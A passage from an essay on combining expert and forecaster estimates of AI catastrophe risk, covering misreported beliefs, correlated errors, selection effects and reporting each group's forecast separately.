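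Private information creates a similar problem. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a useful fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster should usually include the fact in her own answer. This reasoning holds for an obscure news article but not for an unpublished result inside an AI company, which the other team may have no chance of finding. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though by only about 15% on average.

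The 2022 tournament partly avoided the conformity problem by collecting these predictions separately from participants' own forecasts. But scores for the predictions would still be a poor basis for weights. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, so the scores would count against them even if they were right about AI.

### Shared sources and selection effects

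Weights should also allow for people who rely on the same evidence. If n forecasters make errors of similar size, and the average correlation between their errors is r, they are worth about this many independent forecasters:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten strategists count as 1.8 independent forecasters and a hundred count as 2.0. The same formula gives an intermediate result for the four AI questions. At the same correlation, they count as 1.6 independent questions, and the odds are about 5 to 1 in favor of the experts.

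The correction also applies between groups. Suppose two groups of strategists say 10% and one group of technical researchers says 2%. Equal weights give 7.3%. If both groups of strategists rely on the same report and would make the same errors, they should count as one group, which gives 6%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and the technical researchers' errors are independent, the weights that minimise the expected error give 6.6%.

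The official rarely has enough resolved questions to measure these correlations. She could instead ask every forecaster which arguments, reports and data influenced them most. Someone who hadn't seen the forecasts could then group forecasters by their main sources. Cooke and colleagues mention earlier research that found few strongly correlated errors among experts in technical studies, but those experts mostly estimated measurable quantities, unlike forecasters of AI catastrophe.

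Selection effects need a different correction, because people who joined a group for the same reason can be biased even if they use different sources. In surveys, analysts can give more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to answer. In the earlier example, 20% of worried researchers responded but 12% of the others did. Counting each worried respondent as 5 people (1 / 0.20) and each other respondent as 8.3 (1 / 0.12) corrects the worried share from 53% to the true 40%. Real response rates by opinion are unknown, but organisers could estimate them by choosing some non-respondents at random and paying them enough to answer.

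Selection into a career is harder to correct for. Suppose half the people who study the arguments conclude that the risk is 20% and the other half conclude that it is 1%, but the more worried half are five times as likely to become strategists. The average estimate would then be 16.8% among strategists, compared with 10.5% among everyone who had studied the arguments. Nobody knows the real ratio. Asking strategists what they believed before they entered the field would help, though memories are unreliable and people who decided against the career would still be missing.

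The official shouldn't correct for bias only in the group she already distrusts, since technical researchers are also self-selected. Superforecasters earned their status on short-range questions, where predicting little change often works well, so they may be too slow to predict a break with the past.

### Reporting the groups separately

All these corrections require judgement, which is a good reason to publish each group's forecast alongside any pooled figure. A pooled forecast of 1.7% could come from two groups that both forecast 1.7%, or from one that forecasts 3% and another 0.38%. In the second case, new evidence about which group is right could change the pooled forecast a lot. Publishing the forecasts separately also lets readers apply their own weights and later see which group changed its mind.

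The drawback of separate figures is that readers can quote whichever one suits them, and an official who has to make a decision will weight the groups anyway, perhaps without noticing. She can make the choice explicit by working out how much weight would change her decision. If a safety measure is worthwhile when the risk of extinction is above 1%, she should adopt it as long as the experts deserve more than 24% of the weight. Equal weights and the 3-to-1 odds both give them more than that. If the measure is worthwhile only above 2%, the experts need at least 62%, which the 3-to-1 odds give them but equal weights do not. She would then have to decide how far to trust the benchmark results.
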